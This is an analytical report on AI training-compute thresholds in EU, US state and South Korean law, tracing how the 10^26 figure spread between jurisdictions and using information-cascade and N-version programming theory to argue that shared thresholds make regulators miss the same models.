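# Shared training-compute thresholds for AI and the risk that regulators miss the same models

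## What is a training-compute threshold, and what would a correlated blind spot be?

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty or presumption applies to an AI model or its developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities and protect it from theft. Lawmakers use these thresholds to single out the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, because they worry that such models could help people build weapons or mount cyberattacks, or could escape human control.

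The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set one at 10^26 in 2023, but President Trump later revoked the order. Lawmakers elsewhere have used the same measure, often with the same numbers. If the measure has a weakness, several regulators may overlook the same dangerous models. Those models would form a correlated blind spot.

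### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares a FLOP count to the distance a car has travelled, because it measures work done rather than speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At full speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so reaching 10^25 FLOP in that time would take about 53,000 of them.

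For large language models there is a shortcut that needs only two numbers. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it stores what it has learned in parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, derive the shortcut as follows. To make a prediction, the computer runs each token forward through the network, at a cost of roughly two operations per parameter. It then works backward to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much, or four operations per parameter. That makes six operations per parameter for every token. With N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is approximately

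C = 6ND

For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and that Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta gives. The model is therefore above a threshold of 10^25 and below one of 10^26. A fuller calculation by Erben and colleagues, which includes the extra work that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25. The difference is about 6%, too small to move the model across either threshold.

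The simple formula applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and activate only a few at a time, so N has to stand for the active parameters alone. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists a model named Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. Its estimated training compute is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give about 4.1 × 10^25, making the model appear well above the European line.

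Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, accepts either method if the developer judges the estimate accurate to within 30%. When Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. An error of that size matters little unless a model is close to a threshold, since the European and American thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

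There is less agreement about which operations count toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% and developers do it many times. The AI Act instead refers to cumulative compute, which includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. However, when a developer uses distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing "parent" model, the European Commission leaves out the compute used to create the parent. Two laws with the same numerical threshold may therefore cover different models.

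### Why lawmakers chose this measure

The case for using training compute as a threshold begins with scaling laws, which researchers found by training models of many sizes and recording the loss, a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are. As training compute rises, loss falls along a fairly smooth curve. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, meaning better at actual tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if people misuse it or it fails.

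Loss predicts capability less reliably than compute predicts loss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring rather than a sudden change in the model, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model can complete a dangerous task is also asking an all-or-nothing question. Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to capability since the first thresholds appeared. Erben and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the pre-training phase, and that this produced a disproportionate gain in reasoning. They still regard compute as the best proxy available before a model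 is in use.

Training-compute thresholds are practical because regulators can apply them before a model exists, when nobody can yet test its abilities. A developer about to commit thousands of chips to a training run has a compute budget for it. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know one to three weeks before the main run begins whether it will exceed a threshold. Regulators can therefore require precautions, such as protection against theft, during training.

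In principle, outsiders can also check the figure. Cloud companies bill their customers by chip-hours, and a regulator could use those records to estimate the size of a training run without seeing the model's design or its data. But a European regulator would often need foreign help, because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

Training with more compute also costs more, so a compute threshold lets lawmakers spare universities and small firms. In March 2024, Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* estimated the cost of the chips at about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $69 million for one of 10^26, before adding 50% for failures and bugs. Clark predicted that the European threshold would cover more companies than its drafters expected. Compute gets cheaper over time, so a fixed threshold protects small developers less each year.

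### A first filter

Compute is an imperfect guide to risk, and Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, call it "a very crude proxy". In their account, compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, each imperfectly. If each correlation had a strength of 0.8, a figure chosen purely for illustration, and nothing else connected compute to risk, then in a simple linear model the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Risk also depends on things that no property of the model reveals, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

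They conclude that a threshold should serve as an initial filter. A crude measure can justify cheap, easily reversed duties to tell the regulator about the model, test it, and assess its risks. Test results should then determine which costly safeguards the developer must adopt, and the developer should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. Other fields of law work in a similar way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with 45 million monthly EU users has to assess the risks it creates, even though the number of users does not measure those risks.

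The computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether compute is a usable proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she gives too little weight to a threshold's limited purpose. Their reply works well against the complaint that compute ranks models poorly by danger, since a threshold is a filter and doesn't need to rank them. It is weaker when a dangerous model falls below the threshold.

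A training-compute threshold is a filter that can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a model above the threshold that does not pose the risk in question. A miss is a model that poses the risk a law is aimed at but falls outside the law's trigger. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with less than 10^26 operations, but it would be a miss for a law with its threshold there only if it posed the danger the law was meant to address.

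Later stages of testing correct false alarms much better than missed models. A model flagged by mistake goes on to closer examination, which can clear it, and the AI Act lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. A missed model never reaches that examination. Someone has to notice it by other means, and the regulator then needs the power to designate it, which means bringing it under the rules even though it is below the threshold. The European Commission has this power.

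Small specialised models can be dangerous even when their training compute is far below a threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When researchers set it to search for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. If a law meant to prevent AI from helping with chemical weapons relied on a compute threshold, it would miss such a tool. The tool is outside the scope of a law about general-purpose models, so other rules would have to deal with it.

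### What regulators could miss together

A correlated blind spot is a class of models that several regulators miss together more often than they would if their errors were independent. If two regulators each miss one dangerous model in ten, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same model about once in a hundred. If they use an identical trigger, both will miss the same one in ten. Each regulator's error rate is unchanged, but the second no longer catches any of the models the first misses.

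People who worry about shared thresholds may have any of four problems in mind, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most literal correlated blind spot is the joint miss, in which regulators overlook the same models because they all measure the same variable. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that every existing threshold regime bases its duties on training compute and none on inference, the computation a finished model performs when people use it. Developers can raise a model's performance by letting it compute for longer on each question, and this extra computation doesn't count toward any threshold. Setting thresholds at different levels does not remove the problem, because regulators using 10^25 and 10^26 would disagree about Llama 3.1 405B but would both exclude any model below 10^25.

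Common adaptation occurs when developers respond to a threshold by building models that stay under it, which they can do without deceit. If all jurisdictions set the same threshold, a single design satisfies them all. Erben and colleagues expect thresholds to push the whole field towards methods that use little compute, and say this could discourage developers from merging two separately trained models. The compute of the two models may be added together under the law without a proportional rise in their abilities. This adaptation changes which models exist, so a regulator cannot detect it by checking the threshold against past models.

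Shared thresholds also go out of date together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that better algorithms steadily lower the compute needed for a given capability, so any threshold fixed in FLOP comes to exclude models it would once have covered. This would happen to a regulator acting alone, but when regulators share a threshold, no jurisdiction has a current rule while the others revise theirs.

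The remaining problem is that a shared threshold leaves regulators without other rules to compare it with. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey of United States federal agencies in which all of them reported that periodic review had improved their rules at least some of the time. A regulator reviewing a compute threshold would like to know what a different rule would have caught, and the easiest way to find out is to look at a country that has one. If every country has the same rule, regulators can't do this, and nobody can establish that the threshold is a good one even when it is.

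Strictly, a correlated blind spot is only the case where regulators miss the same models. Adaptation and ageing can add models to the blind spot, and without a comparison regulators may be slow to notice it.

Harmonisation means that several jurisdictions adopt the same or equivalent rules. Polycentric governance means that several authorities decide independently and adjust to one another. The two can occur together. For example, if a dozen legislatures each freely copy the same compute threshold from the same earlier law, their rules are uniform but authority remains dispersed among them.

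## Which jurisdictions use the same threshold, and where did the number come from?

The US states of California, New York and Illinois have all set their compute thresholds at 10^26 operations, as has South Korea. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25, one tenth as high. The laws also differ in the second condition they attach to the threshold and in who can change it.

### The thresholds in law

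The three American statutes define a frontier model in nearly the same words. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines it as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on a broad set of data) whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The same definition appears in the amended version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315. In South Korea, the number is in a decree that implements the country's AI Basic Act. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the decree uses the number to identify "high-performance AI".

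Other states have bills pending. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, covers them up to June 2026.

| Measure | Compute threshold (operations) | Second condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
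| EU AI Act | 10^25 for the strictest duties; 10^23 as a guide to which models are general-purpose | None | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Compute cost above $100 million; above $10 million for fine-tuning | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only | In force since January 2026 |
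| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology and risk-based criteria | In force since 22 January 2026; no fines for at least a year |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | In force from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | 10^26 | Revenue of $500 million | Pending in June 2026 |
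| Michigan H.B. 4668 | None | Over $5 million of compute on a model and over $100 million on all models in 12 months | Pending in June 2026 |

The European 10^23 figure comes from the Commission's guidelines rather than the Act itself. It helps developers work out whether their model is general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models have basic duties on documentation and copyright.

Under the three state laws, a developer with little revenue still has obligations. Any developer that crosses the 10^26 threshold must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework explaining how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it does about them,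 and send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. CSIS understates the scope of SB 53 by describing it as covering only models from companies above that revenue threshold.

The second condition in New York's original RAISE Act was that a developer had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators later replaced that test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. The change matters for a start-up with rich investors and few customers, which could easily meet the spending test but not the revenue test.

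Each extra condition on a model or its developer leaves more models outside the rules. South Korea's conditions are the most demanding. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a system must meet all the criteria, including that it represents state-of-the-art technology. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the ministry's draft safety notice, which also combines the threshold with risk-based criteria. The Korean duties might therefore not apply to a model that exceeds 10^26 operations.

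Michigan's bill uses dollar figures rather than a count of operations. CSIS suggests that the $5 million figure is meant to catch models like DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million to train, and that the $100 million figure is meant to account for the many experiments behind such a model.

Summaries of these laws contain mistakes, so the statutes are the safer guide. SB 53 has applied to developers since 1 January 2026, not January 2027 as CSIS says. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025, and because the statute doesn't delay the start for developers, it took effect the following 1 January under California's usual rule. The 2027 dates in the text are for reports by state agencies. The fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, is 3 × 10^25 in the bill's text (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), not 10^25 as CSIS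 says. Several summaries also wrongly define FLOPs as operations per second.

The dates are clearer for the newer laws. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives 22 January 2026 as the effective date of both the Korean Act and its decree. The codified text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives an effective date of 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and many of its duties begin only in 2028.

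Above the threshold, the laws require different things, and some make the number much easier to change than others.

| Law | Operations counted | Main duties | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All training, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model | European Commission, without a new Act |
| California SB 53 | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days; safety framework for large developers | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
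| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement for large developers | Legislature, with advice from a new state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus yearly independent audits for large developers | Legislature, with advice from the state emergency agency |
| South Korea | Cumulative training compute | Manage risks throughout the system's life and report the results | Government, by amending the decree |
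| Executive Order 14110 | Training compute, stages unspecified | Report training, security measures and test results to the federal government | Secretary of Commerce |

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers many more models. CSIS cites May 2026 figures from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of notable models. Epoch listed three models above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26, so by its count the European threshold covers about six times as many. The true counts are probably higher, since many developers don't publish their training compute and outsiders can't always estimate it.

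Several major jurisdictions do not use a compute threshold. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, and Japan's 2025 AI promotion law relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. The United Kingdom tests advanced models through its AI Security Institute, under agreements with developers.

The US federal government has had no binding threshold since President Trump revoked the executive order. CSIS reports that a new order in June 2026 created only a voluntary programme, in which companies can give the government access to models before release. In the same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Congress has not enacted. It would impose the same core duties as the state laws.

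### The power that California removed

California nearly made its threshold easier to revise. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, describes a version of the bill in which 10^26 was only a starting value. From January 2027, the attorney general could have changed by regulation which developers the law covered, with annual reviews. The attorney general would have had to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and input from academics, industry and open-source developers. Any new definition also had to be simple. Developers should be able to tell before training whether the law would apply to them, and outsiders should be able to verify it.

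By September, legislators had removed a regulator's power over the definition from the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that month's hearing lists the removal among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had also dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Under the final law, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the legislature should update the definition. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department's advice must align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow, so a federal threshold could also determine California's advice.

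CSIS compares the lost power to the European Commission's power to designate smaller models, but the resemblance is limited. The July text barred the attorney general from bringing in developers with few resources, or developers far behind the frontier, unless the legislature passed another law. For those cases, the attorney general could only send the legislature a report. The power California gave up would have allowed a lower threshold for a rich company that had learned to train a leading model with less compute.

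California's legislature knew that SB 53 left some models out. One of the bill's findings is that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" and that more legislation may then be necessary. New York's findings are otherwise close to California's, but they omit this warning.

Neither of the later state laws restored the power to alter the compute threshold. New York's office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, but nothing in the Act expressly lets it alter the threshold. The office can recommend changes in an annual report, first due in January 2028. The Illinois agency has until January 2029 to make its first recommendations.

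### How 10^26 spread

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report, and 10^26 applied only until the Secretary did so. A second threshold, 10^23, applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

The order contains no explanation of either number. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the largest models of the time, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The general threshold was about five times higher, so the drafters most likely wanted to cover the next generation of models and leave existing ones alone. That is an inference from the timing. If it is correct, the threshold was based on the size of the largest existing models rather than on the amount of compute at which models become dangerous.

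California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, just over three months after the order. The bill's text shows that its threshold came from the order, because it repeats the order's number and its unusual phrase, "integer or floating-point operations". Its definition of a computing cluster also uses the order's figures, networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The bill added a cost condition and provided for a state agency to set the compute threshold from 2027. It left out the order's separate threshold for biological models.

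Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it targeted (quoted by CSIS). A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold, so his objection applies to that law too. But a model that falls outside SB 53 escapes fewer safeguards, because SB 53 is a transparency law that requires much less of developers than SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

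New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. That version combined 10^26 operations with $100 million in compute costs, and it had a second tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million. CSIS attributes that tier to the attention DeepSeek-R1 had attracted. The final version dropped the distillation tier and, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), replaced much of the text with California's wording.

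CSIS thinks the New York legislators probably saw that a rule about distillation would miss small, powerful models made in other ways. That is a good reason to want a broader rule, but the final text doesn't replace the distillation rule with anything. New York took California's threshold but departed from California on incident reporting. Pozza, Scott and White point out that New York's deadline for reports is 72 hours, while California's is 15 days.

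Illinois followed in 2026. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as "modeled after similar laws in California and New York". Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799*, had gone further by borrowing the title of California's Act and proposing a public computing cluster called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute.

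SB 315 passed quickly once its final content took shape. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first floor amendment on 11 May. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) singles out the mandatory audits as an Illinois addition, but finds that the definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states.

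South Korea's government is the only one in the group that publicly explained why it chose 10^26. In a November 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT said it had considered advances in AI and regulatory trends abroad, such as the American 10^26 standard. A note to the release lists two precedents, the European Union's 10^25 and California's 10^26. Ten months earlier, President Trump had revoked the federal order that set the American standard, so it survived only in a state law that used the same number.

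The Korean ministry chose the higher of two foreign thresholds. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, presents this choice as part of a strategy to apply the law to as few companies as possible. The ministry says that the decree puts promotion of the industry ahead of regulation, which partly supports this interpretation.

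### How Europe reached 10^25

European negotiators were writing their rules for general-purpose models when Biden signed his order. According to CSIS, the order's threshold became a benchmark for them, although they settled on a lower number. Many governments on the Council side were reluctant to regulate the developers of these models at all.

The Commission explained the 10^25 threshold in a set of questions and answers about the Act. It said the threshold captured the most advanced models of the day, which it identified as GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The Commission argued that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough, so it was reasonable to put extra duties on their developers. The Act also lets the Commission amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

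The European threshold of 10^25 has a published rationale, but the executive order and SB 53 contain none for 10^26. Both numbers seem to have been chosen relative to GPT-4, with the European threshold just below that model and the US threshold above it. The Commission did not present 10^25 as the point at which models become able to help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and nobody has published evidence that 10^26 is such a point either.

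### Copying or common advice?

CSIS argues that the frameworks evolved together between late 2023 and 2025, because the same people worked on many of them. It rejects the idea that American states imported European rules through the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Its account also differs from the simplest explanation, that one government picked a number and others copied it.

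CSIS names people and groups involved in AI regulation in both the US and Europe. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice, which spells out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Many of the same campaign groups took part in both places, and some shared philanthropic funders. Largely the same companies lobbied in both, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Key lawmakers in different states also coordinated their bills.

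This explains the similar duties well. Law after law requires safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports, and companies were already doing much of this voluntarily. But it explains the thresholds less well. CSIS finds that the frameworks agree on how to govern a model but not on which models to govern. It traces the American state thresholds to the executive order and suggests that SB 53 then had a "lock-in effect" on the bills that followed. The repeated phrases in the statutes also suggest copying. Copying therefore explains the number better, though shared advisers help explain why so few people objected to it.

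How jurisdictions came to share the number affects how much confidence it deserves. If many experts had compared possible thresholds and agreed on 10^26, their agreement would be evidence in its favour, even though any mistake they made would reach every jurisdiction they advised. Copying the number from one draft to the next adds no such evidence.

### When adoptions stop adding evidence

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models how this can happen even when everyone acts sensibly. An information cascade begins when people find it rational to follow earlier decisions whatever their own evidence shows, so others learn nothing new from their decisions.

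Suppose several legislatures decide one after another whether to adopt a rule that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each commissions a private study that is right 70% of the time, and each can see what earlier legislatures decided but not what their studies found.

The first legislature follows its own study. If the second legislature's study agrees with the first decision, it does the same. If its study disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and it tosses a coin. If both adopt the rule, the third legislature can infer that the first study was favourable and that the second probably was. The evidence as a whole then favours adoption even if the third legislature's own study is unfavourable, so it adopts. The fourth knows that the third would have adopted whatever its study found, so it learns nothing from that decision and faces the same choice. It adopts too, as does every later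 legislature.

If the rule is bad, the chance that the first two legislatures both adopt it is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195, and the chance that they both reject it is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. In the remaining 21% of cases they split, their decisions cancel out, and the next pair starts over. The chance that legislatures eventually settle on the bad rule is therefore 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. A single legislature that relied on its own study would be wrong 30% of the time, while ten that shared their studies and went with the majority would be wrong only about 10% of the time. Ten adoptions in a cascade are only slightly better evidence than one legislature's judgment.

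Parts of the AI record fit this model. Jurisdictions adopted their thresholds one after another, and the later ones could see the earlier choices. The Korean ministry cited foreign thresholds among its reasons. Some contrary information was also lost. New York left its own view about distilled models out of its final law, and Newsom signed a threshold open to the objection he had made a year earlier.

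A true cascade, though, requires each adopter to copy because it believes the earlier ones knew something. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch distinguish this from conformity in which people benefit from doing the same thing as others. State legislators had such benefits, because a common definition makes compliance cheaper for companies, softens their opposition, and answers the complaint that states are creating a patchwork of rules. South Korea may have wanted a high threshold for its own sake. No published record shows a legislature setting aside evidence for another number because California or the White House seemed better informed.

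Legislatures' reasons for copying the 10^26 threshold make little difference to how well their agreement supports it. A legislature that copies for convenience adds even less evidence than one in an information cascade, because it may not have formed any view of the number. The agreement of four jurisdictions is therefore roughly as much evidence as one judgment, and that judgment was a provisional figure with no published reasons. The European Union's 10^25 is partly separate evidence, because its negotiators knew the American number and chose another, but they set their threshold with the same few models in mind.

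In the 1992 model, cascades are fragile. Everyone knows they rest on little information, so a modest amount of new public evidence can change the next person's decision. This fragility helps a legislature that has yet to act more than it helps California, New York and Illinois, where changing the number takes another vote of the legislature.

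## When do several regulators miss the same model?

The more regulators there are, the more it matters whether their errors are independent or identical. Suppose three regulators each miss 20% of dangerous models, a figure chosen only for illustration. If their errors are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of these models. If they use an identical trigger, all three miss the same 20%.

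A shared trigger can let more dangerous models through even when it is the best rule available to each regulator. Suppose two regulators use separate rules that each miss 20% of dangerous models, with independent errors, so that both regulators miss 4%. If both switch to the same rule, which misses only 10%, each regulator misses half as many models as before, but the share missed by both rises from 4% to 10%. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove a similar result about employers who rank job candidates in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Employers who share an algorithm can hire worse candidates overall, even when it is more accurate than each employer's own.

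These calculations compare copying with full independence, which regulators are unlikely to achieve. Even legislators who never read each other's drafts are writing rules for the same AI models, and some of those models are hard for almost any rule to catch.

### Why separate work still produces shared errors

Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. The method would be very reliable if the versions failed independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, showed why they generally would not, even if the teams never communicated.

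Eckhardt and Lee imagine choosing at random from all the programs that programmers might write. For each input, they define θ as the proportion of those programs that get it wrong. Later writers call θ the input's difficulty. In regulation, the input is a dangerous AI model and the program is a rule for deciding which models to oversee. A model's difficulty is then the chance that a randomly chosen rule misses it.

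For a single model of difficulty θ, two separately chosen rules both miss with probability θ × θ. The joint miss across all dangerous models is the average of θ², written E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs from one model to another, equals E[θ²] minus the square of the average difficulty. Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If two rules missed models independently, the probability that both miss the same model would be (E[θ])². The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ. Since a variance cannot be negative, rules drawn in this way never do better on average than independent rules would. They do equally well only if every model is equally difficult to catch.

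Suppose half of all dangerous models are easy to catch and half are hard. Each rule misses an easy model with probability θ = 0.05 and a hard one with probability θ = 0.35, so it still misses 20% overall. Two rules both miss an easy model with probability 0.0025 and a hard one with probability 0.1225, so together they miss 6.25% of dangerous models, compared with 4% under independence. Three rules together miss 2.15%, nearly three times the 0.8% expected under independence.

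The excess arises because a model that one regulator misses is more likely to be hard to catch. In this example, seven out of eight models that one rule misses are hard to catch, so another rule misses 31% of the models that the first rule misses, rather than 20%.

When failures are rare, the gap can be far wider. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this research, gives an invented example in which an average program fails on 0.58% of uses. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 30,000 uses. In the example, they fail together about once in 270 uses, because the failures fall on a few difficult inputs.

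In the extreme case, every regulator uses the same trigger. Then θ is 1 for the models the trigger misses and 0 for all others, so E[θ²] equals E[θ] and the joint miss rate is the full 20%.

### Rules built on different methods

Eckhardt and Lee draw all their programs from one pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods, for instance in different programming languages. An input then has one difficulty under method A and another under method B, and the formula becomes

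P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when models that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two rules miss the same model less often than they would if their misses were independent. For example, if half the models have θ = 0.05 under method A and θ = 0.35 under method B, and the other half have the reverse, the joint miss rate is only 1.75%.

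Littlewood and colleagues suspect that the possibility of a negative covariance is "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity", because nobody designing a real system could justify assuming it in advance. Using different methods helps even when the covariance is positive, which is the more useful result. If two methods are otherwise equally good, a pair of programs that uses both will on average fail together less often than a pair that uses only one.

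The condition that the methods be equally good matters. Suppose a second kind of rule misses half of all dangerous models, independently of the original kind. Together, the two rules miss 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Two rules of the original kind miss only 6.25%, even though they share their hard cases. A regulator that chooses a poor rule to be different may therefore add less protection than one that writes another version of the good rule.

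### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson (1986) report the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

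Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares this experiment with a recent repetition.

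The common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities, so being taught in the same place does not explain the result. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities.

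Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues criticized the experiment. They called the programming casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity, and they claimed that programs written under a more rigorous process could fail independently. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that the Los Angeles studies never tested independence. Those studies counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also argue that the 64-page specification in the main rival study prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for diversity than their own six-page specification.

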